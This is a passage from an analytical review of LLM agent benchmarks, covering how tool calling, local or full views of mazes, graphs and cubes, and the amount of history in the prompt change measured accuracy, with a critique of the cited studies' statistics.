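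Making more of the molecule reports wrong further tested the equation. It lowered *a*₁ towards *a*₀, so differences in call frequency should have mattered less. When half of the reports were wrong, the models' calling habits hardly changed, but the number of comparisons with a wider spread than direct answers fell from 10 of 12 to none.

Some small changes to the harness had a similar effect by making models call tools more consistently. In the main experiment, models requested a tool by writing a line of plain text. When the three models tested used their built-in tool-call format instead, they called a tool on every molecule question under every wording, and the spread was no wider than with direct answers in any of the 12 comparisons. A second version of the tool description also removed the widening, but with a third version the spread was still wider in 9 of the 12 comparisons. An older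 and larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, called tools on at most 3% of the molecule and graph questions when the wording asked for only the option letter, and on at least 61% under the other wordings. It may have interpreted that instruction as a ban on writing anything else, including a tool call.

These results fit those of Chen and colleagues, who found that with built-in tool calling, four rewordings changed each model's average accuracy by no more than about two points. However, every question in their study required a tool call, so the models had less reason to skip one.

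### When the loop costs more than the tools give

On tables, tools lowered the accuracy of all six models compared with reasoning alone:

| Model | Reasoning | Constant tools | Working tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 54% | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 53% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71% | 29% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 74% | 45% | 46% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74% | 68% | 70% |

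The table was already in the prompt, and the tools could only read out rows or columns and do arithmetic. For Gemma-3-12B, the change of −10 points splits into −42 for the loop and +32 for the information, while for Llama-3.1-8B, −33 splits into −36 and +3. On mathematics, tools lowered the scores of four models, left one unchanged and raised one by a point. In music, a tool that was right on only 63% of questions about the key of a piece lowered accuracy on those questions by 4 to 10 points compared with direct answers.

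*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on grade-school word problems with distracting sentences added. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7% when it reasoned without tools, and 86.8% when the prompt was written in the style of tool calling but offered no tools. When it could call a calculator that returned nothing useful, it scored 48.8%. With a working calculator it scored 76.6%, still 14.1 points below its score without tools. In another condition, the tool returned the right answer, but the model scored only 82.2%.

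Zhang and colleagues set out to study distracting text, but distraction can't be the main cause of this loss, because the loss was even larger on the original problems, which don't have the added sentences. On those problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without tools and 75.4% with them.

A tool that returns no information is also an imperfect way to measure how much the tool-calling loop itself lowers performance. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's constant-tools condition, four models kept calling the useless tools until they reached the six-call limit in 17% to 68% of their attempts at table questions. A working tool might have let them finish. Part of Gemma's −42 may therefore be a reaction to useless responses rather than an effect of tool calling in general. If so, the +32 for information is too high by the same amount, though the total of −10 is unaffected. The split depends on what the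 experimenter substitutes for the tool, just as the split in the database study depends on the choice of lookup.

The models in both studies are small or more than a year old, and the loop may hamper stronger models much less. Qwen3-8B mostly reasoned instead of calling tools when its own thinking mode was on, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left this for later work.

### Why call frequency is not a causal effect

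In the accuracy equation, *a*₁ − *a*₀ compares accuracy on different questions, because the model chooses when to call. A model that called only on the hardest questions could be less accurate with calls than without them, even if every call helped. The call frequency can also stay nearly constant while the questions that get a call change. On graphs, Mistral-Small-24B's call frequency varied by only 6 points across wordings, but the model switched between calling and not calling on 38% of the questions.

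Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, use a finer equation that starts from how the model does on each question without tools:

gain from tools = (failures fixed with a call) + (failures fixed with no call) − (successes lost with a call) − (successes lost with no call)

Each term is a share of all questions. The last one covers cases in which a model does worse just because a tool is available, and most of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's losses in Paturi and colleagues' experiment would fall there. These terms count outcomes but don't establish their causes. Ma and colleagues caution that when a failure is fixed without a tool call, the improvement isn't purely an effect of the tool's description. Some answers would change on a second attempt anyway.

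To estimate the effect of a tool call, evaluators need to run the same questions with the call forced and with the tool absent. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with web search on 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.61 without search, 0.76 with forced search, and 0.72 when search was optional and it searched 30% of the time. On factual accuracy alone, forced search improved 44% of the 350 answers that were weak or middling without it, but worsened 32% of the 150 that were good.

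GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with forced search and 0.85 when it decided for itself whether to search. Choosing the better of the no-search and forced-search answers to each question in hindsight would have given 0.94. Wu and colleagues use this figure as an upper bound for perfect decisions about whether to search. It probably overstates the room for improvement, because choosing the better of two noisy answers raises the average even when the tool has no effect. Running the model a second time without search and taking the better of the two no-search answers would show how much of the increase from 0.85 to 0.94 comes from having two attempts.

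## Experiments on how much of the environment the agent sees

A tool call's usefulness depends on the observation it returns, which may cover an entire map or a single square. Benchmarks often change how much the agent sees when they add tools.

### Ten mazes with and without a map

In the maze experiment described earlier, Ghandi and colleagues took away the map when they added tools. The text-only models had a drawing of the maze, in which half the squares were walls. The agents instead had a tool that listed the open squares beside a square they named. Any valid route to the goal counted as a success.

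| Model | Solved with the whole maze in the prompt | Solved by exploring with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o3-mini | 10 of 10 | not tested |
| o4-mini | 10 of 10 | not tested |

All seven models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and ten mazes per model is a small sample. If tools made no difference to GPT-4o, a gap as large as the one between one and six solved mazes would still arise about 6% of the time. The gains for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, made about 16 tool calls per maze but solved none, so the tools did not help it.

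Besides the distances to the goal, the visit marks and the path-assembling tool, the agents with tools had two less obvious advantages. The exploring tool's description did not require them to ask about a square next to the last one, so they could return to an earlier junction in one call instead of walking back. Also, only their prompt included the instruction to think step by step.

Asking a model to reason step by step can greatly affect its score, and so can the way a prompt presents a maze. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models whole mazes without tools, either as a drawn grid or as a list of connected squares. With instructions to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% of small mazes from the lists but only 16% to 34% from the drawings. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost none of the smallest mazes from the lists until the prompt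 asked for step-by-step reasoning, which raised its score to 78%. The text-only models in *GraphWalk* received a drawing and no instruction to reason step by step, while the agents received lists of neighbours.

The format affects some models more than others. Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, found that DeepSeek-V3 solved 70% of small mazes from a list of open squares and 30% from a drawn map, while GPT-4o solved 15% from the list and 14% from the map. A better format alone would therefore probably not explain GPT-4o's gain with tools.

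The conditions differ in so many ways that the comparison doesn't show whether the local view itself contributed to the gain. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini solved all ten mazes without a map, so a map could not have raised their scores. With a map, GPT-4o-mini could have solved at most two more mazes, and GPT-4o at most four more. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt with only ten mazes, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would solve all ten about 6% of the time.

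### Graphs with meaningless labels

Ghandi and colleagues also tested the same models on random graphs of up to 100 nodes. Every label was a meaningless string of letters, so a model could not answer from general knowledge. Each model answered 12 types of question, such as which nodes of a certain type lie within a few steps of a given node, and answered each type on ten graphs. In the text-only setting, the prompt contained the entire graph. The agent had tools for finding nodes with a given property, listing a node's neighbours, listing the values of a property and writing down its thoughts.

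Tools raised the share of exactly correct answers for all five models that used them. GPT-4.1 went from 17.5% to 29.2%, and GPT-4o from 15.0% to 28.3%. But many questions required a list, and exact scoring gives no credit for a list that is nearly complete. The F1 score gives partial credit by combining the share of returned items that are right with the share of right items that the model returned. In Ghandi and colleagues' own results, F1 fell with tools for all five models, from 0.48 to 0.43 for GPT-4.1, although they write that tools improved this score too.

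These two results are compatible. An exactly correct answer has an F1 score of 1, so GPT-4.1's other answers must have averaged about 0.20 with tools and 0.37 without. With tools, the agent gave more exactly correct answers, but its other answers were worse. It may have stopped before seeing all the relevant nodes, as one would expect with a local view.

With tools, GPT-4.1 answered 14 more of the 120 questions correctly, but nine of those were of one type, which asked for nodes whose connection did not have a certain property. On questions about nodes within a few steps, which most resemble exploring a maze, it got seven of ten right with or without tools. Two of the agent's tools also searched the entire graph, so its view was not strictly local.

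The case for tools is stronger on larger graphs:

| Nodes in the graph | GPT-4.1 with tools | GPT-4.1 with the whole graph in the prompt | o4-mini with the whole graph in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.2% | 17.5% | 49.2% |
| 150 | 28.3% | 29.2% | 37.5% |
| 200 | 28.3% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| 500 | 26.7% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

The graphs with 150 or more nodes also had more node types and properties, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the rest. Between 150 and 500 nodes, GPT-4.1 lost 18 pp when it had the whole graph and less than 2 pp with tools. Even the largest graph fitted in o4-mini's context, but the model could hardly use it. A full view can thus hurt performance when most of what it contains is irrelevant. At 150 nodes, though, GPT-4.1 did as well with the whole graph as with tools, so the advantage of tools depends on the graph size a benchmark's designer chooses.

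### Exploring an unknown grid by text

In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) tested nine models in partially visible grids of 19 by 21 squares. The models could not run code or call a planning program. At each step, a model wrote one of four directions, and a simulator carried out the move and revealed a five-by-five window around the new position. Revealed squares stayed on the map, and the model always knew where it and the goal were. This setup is still an agent loop, although it has no formal tool calls.

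The table shows success rates for reaching the goal within 400 moves when the prompt contained no worked examples. Brackets show the average number of moves in successful runs.

| | Easy layout | Medium layout | Hard layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 26 moves | 25 moves | 24 moves |
| GPT-5 | 100% (26) | 100% (48) | 100% (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% (29) | 100% (52) | 100% (43) |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% (60) | 0% | 100% (56) |
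| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% (60) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% (106) | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% (189) | 0% | 30% (207) |
| Random moves | 8% (282) | 3% (316) | 8% (283) |

The remaining three models never reached the goal without examples. A partial view doesn't prevent success, since GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B always reached the goal. The zeros on the medium layout are less informative than they look, because a random walker that succeeds 3% of the time would usually fail all 13 attempts, the number Sandfuchs and colleagues give for each condition.

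The weaker models differ more clearly from chance on a second task, which is to reveal as much of the grid as possible. Random moves revealed 54% of the easy layout and 46% of the medium one, and six of the nine models revealed less than that on both. These models tended to go up and right, got stuck in corners, and repeated the same moves for tens of steps, sometimes more than 100. They could already see all the revealed squares, so a wider view of the explored area would not have helped.

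GPT-5 took nearly twice as many moves as the shortest route on the medium layout. Even a perfect explorer would need some moves to find out where the walls are. The models never played the same grids with the map fully visible, so it isn't clear how many of GPT-5's extra moves were due to the missing map.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to that comparison. Their agent moved one step at a time through a fully visible grid, and they planned to repeat the experiments with most of the grid hidden. In that version, the agent saw squares within a radius of three unless a wall blocked its view, and squares it had seen stayed visible. The prompt included the full conversation and all past moves. GPT-OSS-20B nevertheless backtracked needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends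 it had already seen, and more reasoning effort did not help. GPT-5.1-Thinking made the same mistakes, except that it did not run into walls.

The researchers then dropped the foggy version and give no success rates for it. They judged that the models reasoned almost entirely about the next step from the current square and hardly ever about earlier moves. If so, the fog hurt performance both by hiding squares and by making success depend on memory.

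### Hidden mazes and the random walk

Local views differ in how much they reveal. In *MazeEval* (2025), the model moves by tool call and is told its own position, the goal's position and the number of free squares in each direction. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) gives the model much less information. The model is told the size of the grid and where it starts, and it can detect a wall only by trying to walk through it. It has to find a key, open a treasure chest and leave through the one exit. In some mazes, rivers carry the model in a direction it isn't told, and pits move it to another pit.

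Potapov compared four small models with a random walk. Each score for a model comes from 100 runs, ten on each of ten mazes.

| Maze | Move limit | Random walk | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, plain | 70 | 24% | 11% | 65% | 79% | 28% |
| 4 × 4, plain | 160 | 9% | 4% | 8% | 39% | 17% |
| 3 × 3, rivers | 70 | 22% | 2% | 53% | 51% | 8% |
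| 3 × 3, pits | 70 | 25% | 23% | 36% | 42% | 34% |
| 5 × 4, rivers and pits | 200 | 3% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

MiniMax's 28% in the first row is close to what a random walk achieves within 70 moves, so it is little evidence of an ability to navigate. The move limit also affects how far a good score exceeds chance. On the plain 3 × 3 mazes, GPT-5 Mini succeeded 2.7 times as often as the random walk within 70 moves. Within 35 moves, its score fell to 37%, but that was eight times the random walk's 4.5%. A generous limit gives an agent time to recover from mistakes, but it also gives a random walk more time to succeed, as the arithmetic for the seven-square maze suggested.

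In a few runs on the 5 × 4 mazes, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. When the harness prompted them to write notes before each move, their scores rose to 60% and 70%. The models could have worked out everything in the notes from the history already in the prompt, so the notes didn't show them any more of the maze. Potapov concludes that the models don't build a map internally while they read the history. But writing notes also gives a model more computation before each move, which might help even if it did keep a map. There were too few runs to measure the improvement well, and the lighter models still scored zero with notes.

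### Keeping the map and moving in steps

The large gains in *GraphWalk* occurred when the model no longer had the map, but similar gains can occur when the view doesn't change. Jiang and colleagues describe their mazes as fully observed throughout. In one condition, the model wrote the whole route in one answer. In another, a program moved along corridors and back out of dead ends, and called the model only at junctions. The prompt listed past choices and the dead ends found so far.

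| Maze size | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, junctions only | DeepSeek-V3, one answer | DeepSeek-V3, junctions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2% | 94% | 28% | 80% |
| 10 | 0% | 80% | 6% | 56% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | 0% | 30% |

A control condition used the same program and history, except that a generic prompt did not tell the model it was at a junction and the program did not retreat from dead ends. GPT-4o then solved only 8%, 4% and 0% of the mazes. At size 7, both versions called the model about 16 or 17 times per maze, so the number of calls can't explain the gap between 94% and 8%. Because the prompt wording and the automatic retreat changed together, Jiang and colleagues credit the combination.

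The automatic retreat may explain most of the success. These mazes have no loops, so a program that leaves every dead end and avoids exhausted branches is carrying out depth-first search, however the next branch is chosen. Random choices would also reach the exit if the budget allowed. None of the conditions replaced the model with random choices, so the study doesn't establish how much the model's judgement added. GPT-4o averaged 16 decisions per size-7 maze, although the correct route passes only about four or five junctions, so it evidently did not read the route off the map.

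Maze sizes can't always be compared directly across papers. In one written answer, o3-mini solved 7% of the size-10 mazes in a supplementary test by Jiang and colleagues, but all ten of the ten-by-ten mazes in *GraphWalk*. Jiang and colleagues count only open squares across, so their size-10 maze fills a 21-by-21 grid once the walls are included. Their size-5 maze, at 11 by 11, is closer in size to those in *GraphWalk*, and o3-mini solved 87% of the size-5 mazes even at a low reasoning setting.

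### One cube, four views

A Rubik's Cube makes it possible to vary the view while the agent keeps its tools. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CubeBench*, let agents write and run code to turn a cube. The agent could see the entire cube as a string of 54 letters or as a flat picture of all six faces. In the partial versions, it saw a picture of one face, or of three faces from a corner, and could move its viewpoint to see the rest. Some agents also had a solver that returned the best sequence of turns once the agent had entered the cube's colours. These are the results for GPT-5:

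| Cube and tools | Full, as text | Full, as a picture | One face | Three faces from a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 turns from solved, no solver | 75% | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| 8 to 20 turns from solved, no solver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 to 4 turns from solved, with solver | 100% | 95% | 85% | 0% |
| 8 to 20 turns from solved, with solver | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The corner view led to far lower scores than the single face, even though it shows three times as many stickers, so the amount visible at one time was not decisive. Gao and colleagues explain that GPT-5 could treat a flat face as a regular grid and extract its colours with code, a method that fails on faces drawn at an angle. The full picture had no consistent advantage over the single face either. The scores all come in steps of 5%, which suggests about 20 cubes per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

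Without the solver, every model failed every cube that was eight or more turns from solved, even with a full view in text. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved all the cubes given as text but at most 25% of those given as pictures. On the harder cubes, this difference would not have appeared in a benchmark without the solver, because every model scored zero.

### What an observation reveals about a failure

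An observation can cover the right part of the environment and still leave out information the agent needs. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the environment returns "Nothing happens" after any invalid action. The agent can't tell from this message whether it is in the wrong place or has named an object that isn't there. A more specific message can solve this problem.

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation*, built a system called ALIGN to find such gaps. It uses language models to analyze an agent's failed attempts on training tasks, test hypotheses in the environment, and write a layer of code around the environment. This layer states hidden rules at the start of a task and adds an explanation when an action fails. ALIGN changes neither the environment nor the agent's logic. On ALFWorld, it raised the average success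 rate of five agent designs based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 45.67 percentage points.

Removing the enriched observations while keeping the rules lowered performance by 31.79 pp on ALFWorld and 7.84 pp on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Removing the rules while keeping the observations lowered it by only 6.72 and 2.05 pp. On ALFWorld, the rules alone must therefore have raised performance by about 14 pp and the observations alone by about 39 pp. These gains add up to more than the total gain, so the benefits of rules and observations overlap. An agent that receives an explanation after its first mistake has less need to know the rule beforehand.

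GPT-4.1 rose from 73.88% to 93.28%, so the effect is not limited to weak models. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on ALFWorld gained only 2.99 percentage points in the setup it was trained with, from 89.55% to 92.54%. It had probably learned during training what "Nothing happens" can mean, although a score near 90% also left less room for improvement.

Added explanations could give away the solution. Liu and colleagues checked all 312 messages that the generated code could send and found 21 that described how to carry out a procedure. None of the 21 were in ALFWorld, where the messages only explained how the environment works. These explanations make ALFWorld a fairer test of household planning, but they remove part of the challenge if it is meant to test how well an agent infers hidden rules.

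### Tool output that is cut off

A harness can also show the agent less by cutting off long tool output. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, examined 600 published runs of coding agents from two harnesses and two models. The harnesses had cut 518 of the 56,164 observations. In 468 of these cases, the harness added advice, such as narrowing the search, and in the other 50 it only marked the cut. The agent's next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of the cases with advice and 44.0% of those without.

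This is only an association, because nobody assigned the advice at random. The harness, the model or the type of command may account for some of the difference. The collection also excluded runs that reached their turn limit, where agents that never recovered from a cut would be most likely to appear. Kumar and Pandey did not measure whether the agents found the missing content or whether the advice improved their final success. Still, the results suggest that one added sentence can make agents behave differently in two harnesses with the same length limit.

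### Which combinations researchers have tested

Each cell of the two-by-two table of views and tools has at least one experiment, if the lower row includes agents that write their moves as plain text:

| | Full view | Local or partial view |
|---|---|---|
| **One written answer** | Mazes in Ghandi and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues; Tower of Hanoi lists | Maurya and Liu's summaries of random walks |
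| **Tools or single steps** | Junction choices in Jiang and colleagues; cubes in Gao and colleagues; Tower of Hanoi moves | Mazes in Ghandi and colleagues and Potapov; grids in Sandfuchs and colleagues; cubes in Gao and colleagues |

None of these studies covers all four cells with the same task and models. The top-right cell has the fewest results, and none for mazes. The bottom-left cell has results for mazes, but not with the tools that Ghandi and colleagues used.

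Two more runs on their mazes would fill this gap in the evidence. In one, the agent would keep its tools and also have the map in its prompt, which would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of losing the map. In the other, a model without tools would receive the squares an agent had discovered, with their distances and visit marks, and write a route. Like the read-only lookup in the database study, this run would supply the information without the tool. It would need mazes in which the agent had reached the goal, because otherwise the discovered squares might not contain a route.

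It is hard to change how much an agent sees without changing anything else. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) compares views in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, using control policies built before the test. The standard view is a seven-by-seven window shown from the agent's own perspective, while the full view uses the fixed coordinates of the map. Switching between them changes how the agent has to interpret directions as well as how much it sees. For a related set of tasks, the researchers instead crop the window to five-by-five and three-by-three squares, which leaves the perspective unchanged.

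## Experiments on showing the agent its past moves

An agent with a local view sees only its current surroundings, so what it can use later depends on the history in its prompt. A deterministic agent with no memory repeats itself forever once it returns to the same square, and GraphWalk's marks on visited squares guard against this. A list of past moves should do the same, because the model can check what it has already tried. But the list takes up context, and much of it soon goes out of date. It also keeps the model's wrong guesses in the prompt, where later decisions can build on them, so more history can either raise or lower a score.

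### A race through Wikipedia

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) turns a popular game into a test that combines a local view with a visible history. The player starts on one Wikipedia page and must reach another by following links, for example from "Banana" to "Ferrari". At each step, the prompt contains the title of the current page, the target, every page visited so far in order, and up to 50 links. The model replies with the number of a link. It doesn't see the article's text, so it has to judge from the titles alone where each link might lead. It fails if it hasn't reached the target after 30 steps.

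All models play on the same copy of Wikipedia's links from June 2025. It has 549,232 pages, and every page can be reached from every other. A game's difficulty is the smallest number of links between the start and target pages. The benchmark has 200 easy games, 150 medium ones and 100 hard ones.

| Model | Easy (3 or 4 links) | Medium (5 or 6 links) | Hard (7 or 8 links) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
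| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 66.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5% | 56.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 9.3% | 0.0% |

With only 100 hard games, the gap between the two Gemini models could easily be due to chance. The ICML 2026 version of *LLM-WikiRace* still reports a best score of 29% on hard games. The models it names date from early 2026 or before, so newer, stronger models may do much better.

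Success depends partly on knowing what Wikipedia contains. Ziomek and colleagues asked each model whether one page links directly to another, for 1,000 pairs of pages. Among models without a reasoning mode, those that answered more accurately also won more games. Most reasoning models won more games than their knowledge predicted, by up to 20 percentage points. Ziomek and colleagues attribute this to better planning, but it could also come from the extra computation reasoning models do before each click.

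### Loops with the history in view

To find out how games fail, Ziomek and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 18 games each, three solved and three failed at every level of difficulty. In 66% of its games, Gemini 3 returned to a page it had already visited, and Opus 4.5 did so in 61%. The model's reasoning mentioned the repetition in nearly all of these games, but in many of them the model kept moving between the same pages until it ran out of steps.

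The sample was chosen so that half of its games were failures, so the percentages don't estimate how often the models loop in general. Gemini 3 looped in 13% of all easy games and 86% of all hard games.

In one game, Gemini 3 had to get from "Luminogram", a kind of photograph, to "Ionides", a family of art collectors in London. At step 9 it was on the page "Parthenon" and chose "Athens" as a page likely to link to the British Museum. At step 15 it was back on "Parthenon" and chose "Athens" again for almost the same reason. At step 26 it detected the loop, chose "Ephesus" instead, and won. In another game, it spent nearly all of steps 8 to 30 moving between the pages for two Indian towns, Bawal and Rewari, in search of a nearby village, and lost.

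The study counts any second visit to a page as a loop. Both of these games therefore contain loops, but the definition also includes sensible behaviour, such as returning from a dead end to try another link, which depth-first search requires. Gemini 3 still won 62% of the easy games in which it looped.

Across models, loops and failure were closely correlated, and each additional percentage point of games with a loop came with a success rate about one point lower. Ziomek and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models fail because they can't change their plans, but the figures don't show which causes which. A failed game always lasts 30 steps, while a successful one may end after five, so failed games offer many more chances to revisit a page. If nearly every failed game contains a revisit and nearly every successful one doesn't, the slope will be close to −1 whatever made the games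 fail. Gemini 3's hard games come close to this pattern. It won all of the 14% without a loop and about 10% of the rest, for an overall success rate of 23%.

The main text of the paper reports that Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games and won only 1% of those, but the appendix gives 12% for that win rate. The appendix figure must be closer to the truth, because even if Opus 4.5 had won all eight hard games in which it didn't loop, it would have needed ten more wins, all in games with loops, to reach its overall score of 18%.

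Every run showed the list of visited pages, so the study doesn't measure the effect of the history. Models might loop far more without it. But a visible history isn't enough to prevent loops, since models still looped in these runs. Su and colleagues found the same when their Tower of Hanoi agents repeated old sequences of moves.

The format of the history may be part of the problem. To find out which links it has already tried from "Parthenon", a model has to find every mention of that page in the list and read the title that follows each one. The prompt also leaves out the reasons for earlier choices and any conclusions about what went wrong. A harness could instead mark the links the model has already followed from the current page. Comparing that version with the original list, and with no list, would show how much the information helps and how much the difficulty of extracting it from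 the list reduces that benefit.

Training helped mainly on easy games. Ziomek and colleagues trained the small model Qwen 2.5-7B to choose the link closest to the target, which raised its score on easy games from 22.5% to 67.5% and on medium games from 1.3% to 4.6%, but left its score on hard games at zero. All the training examples came from the first step of a game, when there is no history, so none of them showed how to get out of a dead end.

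### What the list of links gives away

When a page has more than 50 links, the environment keeps the 50 closest to the target and shuffles them. The model does not see the distances, but the selection removes many of the worst moves. Ziomek and colleagues point out that 71% of pages have fewer than 50 links and need no trimming. Trimming probably affects play more than one would expect from that figure, because models deliberately head for pages with many links, such as "France". Gemini 3 described this strategy in 72% of the inspected games and Opus 4.5 in 94%.

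One experiment tested how much the choice of links matters by keeping only the single best link and filling the rest of the list at random. GPT-5 Mini's score hardly changed on easy and medium games and fell from 11% to 7% on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 53% to 33% on medium games and from 10% to 3% on hard ones. The open-weight models mostly stayed within a few points of their earlier scores. The choice of links therefore matters a lot for at least one model, and testing only the others would not have shown this.

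A second check added a summary of the current article to the prompts of six small open-weight models. On easy games, Apertus 8B and Gemma 3 12B each gained 5 points, while Llama 3 3B fell from 51.5% to 31.0%. On medium games, Llama 3 8B fell from 14.0% to 5.3%. The summary was relevant to the choice, so even useful text can evidently make a small model do worse. A history also adds text, and much of it is less useful than a summary of the current article.

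### Taking the history away

*AstroMemBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that the Wikipedia game lacks. Its agent, which uses the model GLM-5.3-Flash, receives 30 turns of mission records and then a simulated spacecraft task that depends on them. In one pair of tasks, the agent has to put away a supply line. The request and the available actions are identical, but in one history the line has been connected to a port and must be disconnected first, while in the other there is only a plan to connect it, so the agent can stow it directly.

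In the same-session condition, the records are still in the prompt when the task begins. In the new-session condition, the harness restarts the agent, which keeps only what the harness has saved. Across 2,240 tasks, the agent scored 62.0 points higher on a 100-point scale in the same session than in a new one. External memory narrowed this gap to 11.9 points with Mem0, which extracts and stores important facts, and to 29.2 points with a simpler system that searches stored fragments of the records.

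The 62-point gap is large because Wu and colleagues wrote every task to depend on its history. In a puzzle such as Tower of Hanoi, the current position contains everything needed to choose the next move, so removing the history might not lower the score. The 30 turns are also records the experimenters supplied, not the agent's own moves, so the result provides little evidence about loops.

The same benchmark isolates the effect of irrelevant history. Wu and colleagues compared a history of about 70,000 tokens with a version that left out the routine operational records but kept the important evidence and the misleading details. The routine records lowered the same-session score by 9.0 points. In a new session, where the history was no longer in the prompt, they made a difference of only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The loss therefore seems to come from having the extra text in the prompt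 while the agent acts.

### How many turns to keep

Most harnesses for long tasks show the agent only part of its history. They commonly use a sliding window, which keeps the most recent turns and drops the rest. The amount of history kept matters especially for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because each screenshot uses many tokens.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that keeps the last three screenshots and all past actions. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 89.5% on 93 desktop tasks that involved several applications. A version that kept only the latest screenshot scored 82.9%, and one that kept them all scored 84.0%. Yu and colleagues explain that an agent copying values from a spreadsheet into a document needs to see both windows, but an agent with every screenshot has to work out which old ones still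 apply.

The experiment doesn't properly test that explanation, though it is reasonable. Both weaker versions also lacked notices that the full harness adds to the prompt, such as how many actions remain, which windows have unsaved work and which calls keep failing. The loss of 5.5 to 6.6 pp may come entirely from the missing notices. Only the two weaker versions differ from each other in screenshots alone, and their results differ by about one task out of 93. However, seven runs reached the limit of 100 actions with one screenshot, compared with three with all of them, which suggests that a short visual memory does some harm.

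Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found no steady trend in *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms*. They gave the model Doubao-Seed-1.8 its full written history and varied how many past images or clips it could see. It solved 65.6% of 499 tasks with one, 61.1% with two and 64.9% with three. The dip is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why two observations should be worse than both one and three.

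*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on professional engineering software, varied how many full turns of history the agent saw, including the model's own output. It compared windows of 5, 10 and 15 turns on 100 tasks. The best length differed between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash improved steadily up to 15 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.6 with 10 turns and 36.7 with 15. Kimi K3's score fell from 26.2 to 20.1 when the window grew from 10 to 15, and the model's cost rose by about half.

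Kimi K3's drop may be due to chance. With the longer history, five tasks went from a zero score to a positive one, and 11 went the other way. If history length made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 21% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's total did not change, but it too gained seven tasks and lost seven. If Kimi K3's drop is real, it could change the benchmark's ranking. The main evaluation gives every model a 15-turn history, and Kimi K3 finishes about two points behind three other models. A gain of six points from a shorter window would put it ahead of all three, unless they also did better with a different length. The experiment had no run with the complete history. Some tasks allow 200 turns or more, so even the longest window covers a small part of a long run.

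Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, included the full history in a similar comparison, on 40 office, coding, security and web tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| History in the prompt | Average score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.5 | 1.89 million |
| Window of 20 | 68.7 | 2.02 million |
| Window of 10 | 62.1 | 1.98 million |
| Window of 5 | 56.4 | 2.95 million |

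The shortest window used 56% more tokens than the full history, even though each prompt could hold less, presumably because the agent took more steps to rediscover information it had lost. A short history can also lower the score, and under a fixed token budget the two effects would add up. With 40 tasks, the smaller score differences are weak evidence. If a fifth of pass-or-fail outcomes changed between identical runs, as in the database study, the scores of two such runs would typically differ by about 7 points. These tasks give partial credit, which may reduce the noise somewhat.

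### Masking, summarising and deleting

A harness can shorten old turns instead of dropping them. Masking replaces an old observation with a short placeholder but keeps the action that produced it. Yu and colleagues' harness does this with screenshots, and its placeholder includes a warning that the screen may have changed since. Summarising uses a language model to condense the earlier turns, but this requires extra model calls, and the summary may leave out something important.

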